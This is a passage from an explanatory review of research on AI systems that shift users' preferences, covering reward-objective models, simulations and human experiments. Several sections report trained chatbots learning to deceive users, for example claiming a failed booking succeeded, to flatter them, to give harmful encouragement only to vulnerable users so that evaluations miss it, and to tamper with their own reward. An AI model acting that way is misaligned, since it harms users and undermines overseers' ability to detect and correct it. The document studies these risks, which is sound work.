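In his case nothing outside him changes, so there is only one situation. Conspiracy content makes him a believer or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. He scores the two actions like this:

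| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as a sceptic. The first act of influence scores −100 because a sceptic evaluates it, and each later one scores 100 because a believer does. Over H steps, constant influence yields −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing yields 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but influence scores higher over three or more. It yields 100 against 30 over three steps and 800 against 100 over ten.

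### Which Bob keeps the score

These sums let each Bob score the steps he lives through. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and compare it with letting Bob's last self or his first self score everything. With R(θ, t) as shorthand for the score that a person in state θ gives to step t, the system maximises the expected value of one of these sums:

- real-time reward: Σ R(θₜ, t)
- final reward: Σ R(θ_H, t)
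- initial reward: Σ R(θ₀, t)

For three steps, Bob's numbers give these totals:

| Who scores | System does nothing | System influences Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Each self in turn | 30 | 100 |
| The final self | 30 | 300 |
| The initial self | 30 | −300 |

Final reward constrains influence the least, because it never counts Bob's objections as a sceptic. It favours converting him even if there is only one step, since Bob, once converted, scores his conversion at 100.

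Real-time reward is closest to how developers train recommender systems with reinforcement learning, where the reward is usually engagement, such as a click, from the user as they are at that moment. It seems reasonable to care about how people feel at each moment of their lives, but adding up the rewards treats scores from different selves as if they were on one scale. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the sum favors influencing a person even though both their original and influenced selves would rather the system never did. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over two steps, influencing the person and then stopping yields 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving them alone yields 5 + 5 = 10.

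Defending real-time reward by arguing that Bob's scores are wrong could lead to an endless contest between his sceptical and believing selves. If the sceptical Bob truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score the first act of influence at −10,000, so that influence would not become worthwhile until the 113th step. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and the sceptic could respond in kind. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

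Another of their examples uses the cooking game Overcooked, in which players put onions into pots and deliver finished soups. A human player starts out liking only the deliveries, but comes to like whatever she does. Each onion she adds moves her liking for adding onions halfway towards its maximum of 1, from 0 to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8. A soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so someone who loves adding onions can get more enjoyment from each soup. A robot partner that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until she gives up and starts adding onions. Her preferences adapt to the options the robot leaves her, so it can change them without persuading her.

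Final reward resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on human judgments. Annotators read alternative replies and choose the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to score highly with the reward model. The annotators judge each reply after it has affected them, so flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can all raise its score. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison stretches the idea of preference change, because it treats each fragment of a word as a step and assumes that the annotator returns to the same starting state before reading the next reply. The comparison also differs from Bob's case in that the annotators are usually not the chatbot's users. The incentive is then to influence the annotators, and it extends to users only if what works on annotators also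 works on them.

Initial reward resembles learning what someone wants once and then training a system to pursue it over long interactions. It protects Bob's scepticism only because he started as a sceptic. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and if he became sceptical by chance, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot that learned the preferences of a patient, Charlie, while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

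Maximizing initial reward doesn't even guarantee that the person stays the same. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet. Judged by his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would lose 10 units of reward per step once he became a poet.

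All of these comparisons between objectives and training methods depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the information available to the system reveals the person's cognitive state. In practice, a reward model mixes the judgments of many people in many moods. Carroll and colleagues think this makes the model unlikely to strike the right balance between a person's selves. That seems right, but the mixing also makes it harder to predict the direction of any resulting influence.

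### Long and short horizons

To say that a system has influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of never acting as the baseline. By their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would under the baseline. This includes changes that are only side effects of the optimal policy. Everitt and Hutter use a narrower idea, in which a system has an instrumental goal to cause something only if causing it increases the reward. The broader definition makes sense for people because a side effect may harm them as much as a deliberate change.

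Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, real-time reward always creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers cases with finitely many situations and actions, no element of chance, and just two cognitive states, the original θ₀ and an influenced θ′, where the person can never return from θ′ to θ₀. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. Let s′ be the situation just after the influence, and let π₀ range over the policies that never influence the person. If some policy π satisfies

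r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε, then for every sufficiently large H, all the policies that maximise real-time reward influence the person. In words, if the person's scores can average more after the change than they ever could without it, a long enough horizon makes changing the person optimal.

The proof works because the system loses reward once, when it changes the person's preferences, and gains reward at every later step. When it converts Bob, the system loses 110 compared with doing nothing and then gains 90 per step, so it comes out ahead by the third step. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, who recovers when the system leaves him alone, but it would if his conversion were permanent. If the initial loss were ten times as large, the system would come out ahead at the fourteenth step. In the model, the later gains eventually exceed any finite loss.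 The theorem describes the best policy, but a real training process may never find it, especially if the system has to try something unrewarding many times before the benefit appears.

Keeping horizons short rules out influence that takes many steps, but a system can still be rewarded for influence through clickbait. For example, a trusting user might give a recommender 5 points for a proper news story and 8 for clickbait, but become disillusioned after clickbait and give only 1 point for anything afterwards. (The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from Carroll and colleagues.) A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, because 8 beats 5. A system that looks two steps ahead chooses news, because 5 + 5 beats 8 + 1. The short horizon causes the harm here because it leaves out the user's later disillusionment. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring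 longer horizons.

Lengthening the horizon can in turn make addiction more rewarding for the system, since building a habit takes time, so there may be no safe direction in which to change the horizon. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed cases, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence loses 10 in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

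It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, without planning any later recommendations. But those later recommendations affect how long the user watches. If the company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains the predictor on the results, the process gradually improves the whole sequence of recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, it arrives at the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. On real platforms, predictions are poor, users change for other reasons, and companies filter and reorder the recommendations. Nobody has worked out how much these complications weaken the effect.

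### The same numbers with a different story

The model's most serious limit is that it can't distinguish a welcome change from a sinister one. For example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants nudges even for times when she is tired. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would like the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

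Carroll and colleagues accept that including more facts in the model, such as how the change happens, might separate the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could anticipate and record everything relevant in a setting as varied as social media. Their model also gives people no direct way to express preferences about how their preferences change. Bob can give a low score to seeing conspiracy content, but he can't separately score the transition from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences, and Kanwal and Tran use them to limit what a system may do.

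θ also conflates things that the philosophy of preference change distinguishes. A lie, a meal and a religious conversion can all change it. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to that person now. Such a method may represent a weak chess player as trying to lose, or a man who has just eaten breakfast as no longer caring for it. Under the strict definition, a hotel robot that brought a hungry guest dinner before asking for a rating would have influenced his reward function.

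Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, add that reward functions often mix fundamental preferences with derived ones. If someone buys fluoride toothpaste only to prevent cavities and then stops believing that it works, her θ changes although her goal does not.

People's stated evaluations can also depend on how researchers ask for them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies deliberate attempts to influence people's stated preferences so that they fit a learning algorithm's assumptions. For example, an algorithm might assume that someone comparing two clips of a robot adds up the rewards in each clip, or judges how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Teaching an annotator to compare clips in one of these ways may change her answers without changing what she wants the robot to do.

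Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that θ is a mixture and argue that separating its parts is very difficult and requires its own value judgments. That is a fair defence of their method, but it means that someone who finds an influence incentive in a real system must still ask whether the system would be changing values, beliefs or just moods.

### Influence through prediction

A system can have an incentive to change people even if nobody rewards it for their approval. If its task is to predict what people will do, it can succeed by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict. If Finley watches jazz 60% of the time and boxing the rest, a system that always predicts jazz is right 60% of the time. If the system also chooses what Finley sees, and a month of jazz clips raises jazz's share to 95%, the same prediction is right 95% of the time, even though the system has learned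 nothing new about Finley.

In 2022 the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner introduced performative power, a measure of a firm's ability to change people's behaviour. It is roughly the largest average change the firm could cause by switching to a different algorithm. The more performative power a firm has, the more it can gain by steering people instead of responding to them as they are. Personalisation increases this power, and competitors and outside options reduce it.

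The idea is useful because it concerns what a firm could do, whatever its system currently optimises, and because researchers can estimate it from behaviour without knowing anyone's θ. Since it is based on behaviour, though, it doesn't measure preference change. A platform that moves an item to the top of a list may get many more clicks on it without changing what anybody likes.

### Training on simulated people

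Researchers first used simulations to test whether trained systems actually find such strategies. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, and calculated an item's value to the user by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. At each step, a recommender offered a list of items, the simulated user chose one, and the user's preferences shifted according to a model from earlier research.

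A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement drove the whole group's preferences towards one spot. One that considered only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender, preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On a measure of how far each recommender pulled users from that natural path, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-term one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for such shifts. Evans and Kasirzadeh had reported a similar effect in a simulation of political content, where the system learned to polarise users with early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably.

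These simulations confirm that the incentive also arises outside examples with two actions. They can't show how strong it is on a real platform, because the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how preferences change. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, turned to chatbots. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same model also played the users, except that in one setting GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, supplied their ratings. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts and covered four kinds of use:

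| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they already wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them and leave out the bad consequences |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about errors in the booking system | To say that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having tried the harmful option, which they then enjoyed | To play down the drawbacks, so that more of them tried it |
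| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, but not all of it is preference manipulation. The false report about a booking misleads the user about the world, like the car's faulty GPS signal. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly exploits what users already want. Only the advice setting comes close to changing the person who gives the score, since those users start undecided and give higher ratings after acting on the advice. Williams and colleagues describe that setting as unrealistic, because every simulated user enjoys the harmful choice.

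In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to treat everyone else properly. A company that tested such a chatbot on typical users would probably find nothing wrong, and the manipulative versions often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Real users should be harder to target because they would give less obvious cues than a written description of their character, but a chatbot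 that remembers months of conversation would have many more cues to use.

A later study, *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. It gives another reason for caution about such results, which is that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a model for making things up, and this might discourage some of the bad behaviour. The study leaves training on real human feedback to future research. Other experiments have found language models tampering with their own reward or skewing the preference data that trains them.

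*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to actual practice by testing a preference model, the kind of reward model that stands in for human judges when a company trains an assistant. The researchers tested whether it favoured disempowering replies, such as those that make a value judgment that the user should make. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several replies to the same message and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, choosing from a larger number should have made them much more common. The preference model did not strongly favour them, although users sometimes rate such replies favourably.

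This is encouraging, but it covers only one preference model, which its developers had trained to reward harmlessness and honesty as well as helpfulness. *Who's in Charge?* adds that if preference data mostly record how satisfied people are at the time, standard training may not reliably reduce disempowerment either. Also, because the test selected single replies, it could detect whether the preference model favored replies that please people immediately, like clickbait. It could not detect whether the model favored a strategy like Bob's conversion, which loses points at first and gains them only from the third step.

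## What experiments and usage data show about AI and people's preferences

Studies with simulated users can show what a system learns to do, but finding out whether that behaviour works on people requires real participants. Several research teams have measured people's judgments or preferences before and after they talked to a chatbot. People's answers moved, usually by less than one point on a rating scale. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also helped to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations.

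### Moral judgments

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act under secret instructions to change the rating, arguing for leniency if it was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

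The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who experienced all three kinds of conversation.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The published effect sizes make these changes look larger than they are. Cohen's *d*, the usual measure of effect size, divides a difference by how much people's scores vary. For the change towards strictness after two weeks, the paper's abstract reports a *d* of 2.069 and its results section reports 2.269. Dividing the change in the table by the typical spread of ratings gives only about 0.95. Researchers calculate *d* in several legitimate ways, but the raw averages are a safer guide. Ratings rose by about one and a half points when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell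 by about half a point when it argued for leniency.

Some of this movement would probably have happened anyway. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the high and low ratings in the neutral rounds. Neither group had moved significantly after five minutes, so the chatbot's immediate effect seems real. But over the next two weeks the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell too, while the ones the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The two-week figures therefore probably overstate how much lasting leniency the chatbot caused. The study also didn't test a chatbot that discussed the manager even-handedly, which might have moderated people's ratings as well.

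The chatbot chose which side to argue based on the participant's rating. It then worked mostly by asking questions and raising considerations, much as an ordinary persuader might, such as the harm an act might do or the pressure the person was under. If one participant gave the manager a 7 and another gave him a 3, it would defend him to the first and criticise him to the second, without telling either what it was doing. This fits Klenk's account of manipulation well, because the chatbot picked considerations according to which way they would push the participant.

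Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because people can like a salesman and find him convincing while knowing that he is selling something. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was designed to do would have been a more direct test.

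It is also doubtful that the chatbot changed anyone's moral values, despite the paper's title. Participants changed their judgments of particular acts, but their ratings of how much punishment each person deserved changed much less consistently. When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants judged the acts less wrong but did not want significantly less punishment for them. A change in a basic value should have affected both answers.

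People can also come to hold a view by writing in its favour. Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported in 2026 that biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues. According to Teng and colleagues, this happened even when the researchers had explicitly warned users about the bias. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which describes the same line of research, adds that most participants did not notice the influence. The suggestions also changed attitudes more when they came from an interactive assistant than when they appeared as fixed text. Writing may change attitudes because people infer what they think partly from their own behaviour, including what they have just written. If so, a warning may not help much, because users would still take the finished essay as evidence of their views.

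### Value priorities

Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when the AI, unlike in these experiments, has no side to take. In their preregistered study, meaning they had published their plan in advance, 200 US adults read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice on each. In one, somebody must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. Before writing advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed these systems to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the third dilemma.

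After each dilemma, participants answered part of a standard values questionnaire, rating how much they resembled various people described in it. Rahman and colleagues combined the answers into a score for personal as opposed to social focus:

(4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

OC is openness to change, and SE is self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. CO is conservation, which covers security and tradition, and ST is self-transcendence, or concern for others and the wider world. Each is measured relative to the person's average answer, and its weight is the number of questions about it. A score of zero means someone considers personal and social values equally important.

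Compared with people who only read the summary, participants moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after talking to Claude and 0.31 after talking to Gemini (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). Almost all of this shift came from higher self-enhancement scores. Participants did not report caring much less about others.

After the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, the three groups that had talked to an AI differed from the readers by less than 0.1 points. Roughly a third of this convergence came from the readers, who had themselves drifted towards personal focus, so the AI groups had not quite returned to where they started.

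The cause of the shift is unclear. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra thinking may have mattered more than anything the AI wrote. The study did not compare the AI systems with a human conversation partner, so talking to a thoughtful friend might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues point out that all three systems moved people in the same direction, and connect this with earlier evidence that such systems lean towards the values of Western, educated and rich populations. That is possible, but the systems also had the same instructions and discussed the same three dilemmas, which could explain the shared direction.

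Values are supposed to be stable, so a change that disappears within one task looks more like a change in what was on people's minds. It could still matter if someone makes an irreversible decision, such as accepting the job, during those few minutes. The study can't show whether this would happen, because the researchers did not score which option people recommended.

The difference from Teng's two-week result may be partly due to method. Teng's participants rated the same eight acts each time, so they could remember their earlier answers or the arguments about each act. Someone who remembered a good excuse for the manager might keep rating him leniently without having become more lenient about anything else. Rahman's participants never saw the same dilemma or question twice.

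### Whom people turn to

Other studies have tested whether using AI changes people's preferences between AI and other people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had participants recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant, then assigned partners at random, regardless of these preferences. The final analysis of two such experiments covered 944 people. Of those who talked to an AI for five minutes, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

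Most of the difference between the two groups seems to come from people who found talking to a stranger better than they had feared, rather than from people coming to prefer the AI. About 68% of participants assigned to an AI had wanted one from the start, and their preference hardly changed. Among those assigned to a person, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. These participants rated their human partners as much less judgmental than they had expected, though not more supportive. The before-and-after comparison is inexact because the second question was about a future experience and specified a human stranger.

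People who talked to the AI also rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had before, whether or not they had wanted to talk to it. Like Daniel, who found out what jazz was like by listening to it, they revised their beliefs through experience. Such a change is unlikely to be manipulation if the new belief is accurate. But accuracy is hard to judge here, because people who had chosen the AI rated its empathy higher than people who hadn't, while an automated assessment found its replies equally empathic in both groups.

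Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a longer trial, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some of them to discuss personal matters, some to discuss non-personal matters and some to discuss anything they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a person. Overall, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended heavily on the topic:

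| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

This is among the best evidence that conversations with AI can change a preference that matters in people's lives, because all three groups used the same chatbot every day and only the topic differed. But the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group already chose an AI. Random assignment would usually leave a smaller gap, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for these initial preferences, but they could not adjust for every other way the people who stayed might differ. They also asked participants only what they would prefer, and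 did not record whom participants actually turned to.

Participants whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose an AI at the end. The causation could run the other way, since people drawn to AI may confide in it more and so receive more validation. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a similar question. For three weeks, US adults discussed personal problems with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, or one that challenged them. A fourth group used no chatbot, and the four groups totaled 1,364 people. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

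Most people would rather take a personal problem to a friend or relative than to a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used an agreeable chatbot than among those who used a neutral one (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared early and persisted through the three-week study. People with the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

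Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless agreement raises the standard by which people judge their friends. With the neutral chatbot, participants rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the AI at understanding them. With the agreeable chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for much of the fall in satisfaction. If they are right, the process is roughly the opposite of sour grapes, because these users think less of what they already have, rather than of what they can't have, like Elster's fox. But a statistical link between two ratings from the same people can't establish that one caused the other, and a difference of 0.19 points is small.

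In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the agreeable one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Training on this kind of approval rewards a system for flattery. The preference is also open to criticism, even though nobody hid anything about the conversation itself. The chatbot had instructions to agree with whatever people told it, so feeling understood was poor evidence that it had understood them. A defender could reply that some people simply want to feel understood, and the chatbot gave them that feeling.

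In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot has more influence when it knows its user. They had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about them. Personalisation mostly made no detectable difference. It did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance, or regret what they had shared.

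Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, found it more competent, and became readier to accept that people might share intimate information with an AI or look to one for friendship. Those who used the version with memory or the one with no personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire summary did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser, but they did not test this explanation.

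Because everyone in that study used a chatbot, it can't show that AI caused the changes over time. Five days of thinking about boundaries and strained relationships might make people warier of asking a friend for advice, even without AI. The other trials have a milder form of the same problem. Shi's month-long trial had no group without AI. Ibrahim's had one, but its main results compare the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one. These studies are therefore better evidence of how one kind of AI conversation differs from another than of how using AI affects people in general.

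### Disempowerment in real conversations

In an experiment, the researchers decide what people talk about and for how long. *Who's in Charge?* instead covers 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Its central concept is situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. they have false beliefs about reality;
2. their value judgments are not true to their own values;
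3. their actions do not fit their values.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could disempower her in different ways. It could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her without her noticing into judging that economic needs should come first, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed Claude moral judgments or important personal decisions. A patient's relationship with a doctor also has this potential, even if the doctor always acts as the patient would wish. Claude models sorted the conversations and rated how severe the potential was. In tests, over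 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which involved false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance, or told them that their partner was a narcissist and they should leave. These rates apply only to Claude and may be quite different for other chatbots and their users.

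The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270 conversations. In many of those 270, users had sent a romantic partner or relative a message that Claude had written or coached them on. Afterward, they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." These users still had their own values, so they could see that the messages didn't express those values.

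The analysis detected no case in which Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgments, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The method depended on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation, and a person might regret a decision only a month later, or tell only a friend. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't compare a person's values over time.

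A more basic problem is that people whose values have been successfully changed, like Beth, don't regret the change, so researchers can't use regret to detect it. Most users who had adopted a false belief showed no regret either, but the researchers could still identify them from their beliefs and actions. A person's values can change without any false belief for researchers to find.

*Who's in Charge?* also draws on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted against their values or made value judgments that were not their own. This second dataset therefore did contain some cases of distorted value judgment, but the researchers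 often identified them by the regret users expressed, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs up. We can't use the low ratings to draw conclusions about people whose values changed without their regretting it.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025. The cause is unclear. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

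### Whether anyone lost agency

The experiments show that conversations with AI can change what people say they prefer, but they provide much less evidence about how long the changes last. Only Teng's participants answered questions after a long break from the experimental chatbot. Shi, Ibrahim and Akbulut asked their final questions while people were using the chatbot or just after they finished, so a preference for AI might have faded within a week or lasted for years.

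None of these studies measured a loss of agency. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes situational disempowerment from a loss of capacity. The woman whose AI-drafted comment misstated her position, for example, could still write her own comment the next day. Two of the trials came closer to measuring agency. Akbulut and colleagues asked people about their general confidence in their own abilities, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured intellectual humility, which includes being ready to accept that one may be wrong. Neither trial found a difference between the versions of AI it compared. But both relied on self-reports, and someone who has become less able to reconsider her views may not know it.

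The most worrying cases are the Claude users who seemed unable to make small decisions alone. Some consulted it before almost every action, asking questions such as "should I shower or eat first," and a few wrote that they couldn't think for themselves. This looks like a reduced capacity to choose, but we can't tell from a single conversation whether relying on Claude caused the difficulty or whether they already had it and found Claude helpful. Some of them may have needed that help to get through the day.

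A study of agency would need to test whether people can still change their minds. Teng and colleagues could have told participants afterwards about the chatbot's instructions and asked them to rate the manager again. If people had returned to their old ratings, the chatbot would have influenced their judgment without damaging their ability to correct it. If they had kept the new ratings, the researchers could have asked why, since some may have been given an argument they still found convincing. The experiments with biased writing assistants come closest to such a test, because warnings failed to prevent the shift in attitudes. That suggests people have limited control over such influence as it happens, but it doesn't show whether they could undo it later.

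It would also help to know what people wanted beforehand. If a woman in Shi's trial had said at the start that she wanted to depend less on her friends, her new preference for ChatGPT might count as progress by her own standards. The same answer on the final survey would be a reason for concern if she had said she was afraid of drifting away from them. Asking her again after a month without the chatbot would show whether she could still go back.

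## Limits on how far an AI system may shape preferences

Follow-up surveys can reveal a loss of agency only after it has happened, but developers must decide in advance what a system may do to its users. Computer scientists have proposed building rules into the system's objective, while legislators and companies have written rules in ordinary language. Each rule depends on a view about which preference changes are legitimate, though its authors don't always state it.

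### Scoring against a baseline

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for a system that can change the person who scores it. One of them scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing. Writing π₀ for the policy of doing nothing, the system maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π₀) · R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The system no longer gains by converting anyone, because a converted person's scores count only if the conversion would have happened anyway.

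Conspiracy content would turn Bob from a sceptic into a believer. Without the system he would have stayed a sceptic, so the system scores every step as a sceptic would and leaves him alone. If Bob had started as a believer, he would have returned to scepticism after one step if the system did nothing. The system would therefore show him conspiracy content once, while it was still scoring as a believer would, and then stop. Under initial reward, it would have kept him a believer for good.

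This rule treats whatever would have happened anyway as legitimate. It resembles a historical test, but it doesn't require the alternative history to be a good one. If Bob's brother-in-law would have converted him next month anyway, the scores he would give as a believer count from next month on.

The rule also handles clickbait badly. In the earlier example, the user would have stayed trusting without clickbait, so the system scores every step as a trusting user would, giving clickbait 8 points and news 5. It therefore serves clickbait forever. The rule removes the reward for changing her, but it also prevents her disillusionment from affecting the scores.

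A stricter rule lets the system maximise real-time reward only through policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been:

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀).

This protects Bob, but θ includes beliefs and moods as well as values. Taken literally, the rule could stop an assistant from telling a traveller that her train is cancelled, since the news would change how she rated its next suggestion. It would also forbid a tutor from getting a pupil interested in algebra, even by honest means. The rule treats every change the system causes as illegitimate, though people accept some changes caused by teachers and friends.

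Another option is to privilege one set of preferences, θ*, and score everything by it. The system then never shows Bob conspiracy content if θ* belongs to the sceptical Bob, and always does if it belongs to the believer. Nothing in the formula determines which Bob to choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, uses the preferences people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. This amounts to an endorsement test with an idealised judge. But nobody can interview an idealised Bob, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any real person could reach the required state of mind.

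### Unanimity among possible selves

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule of their own, which avoids choosing between a person's selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that the system could bring about likes it at least as much as inaction:

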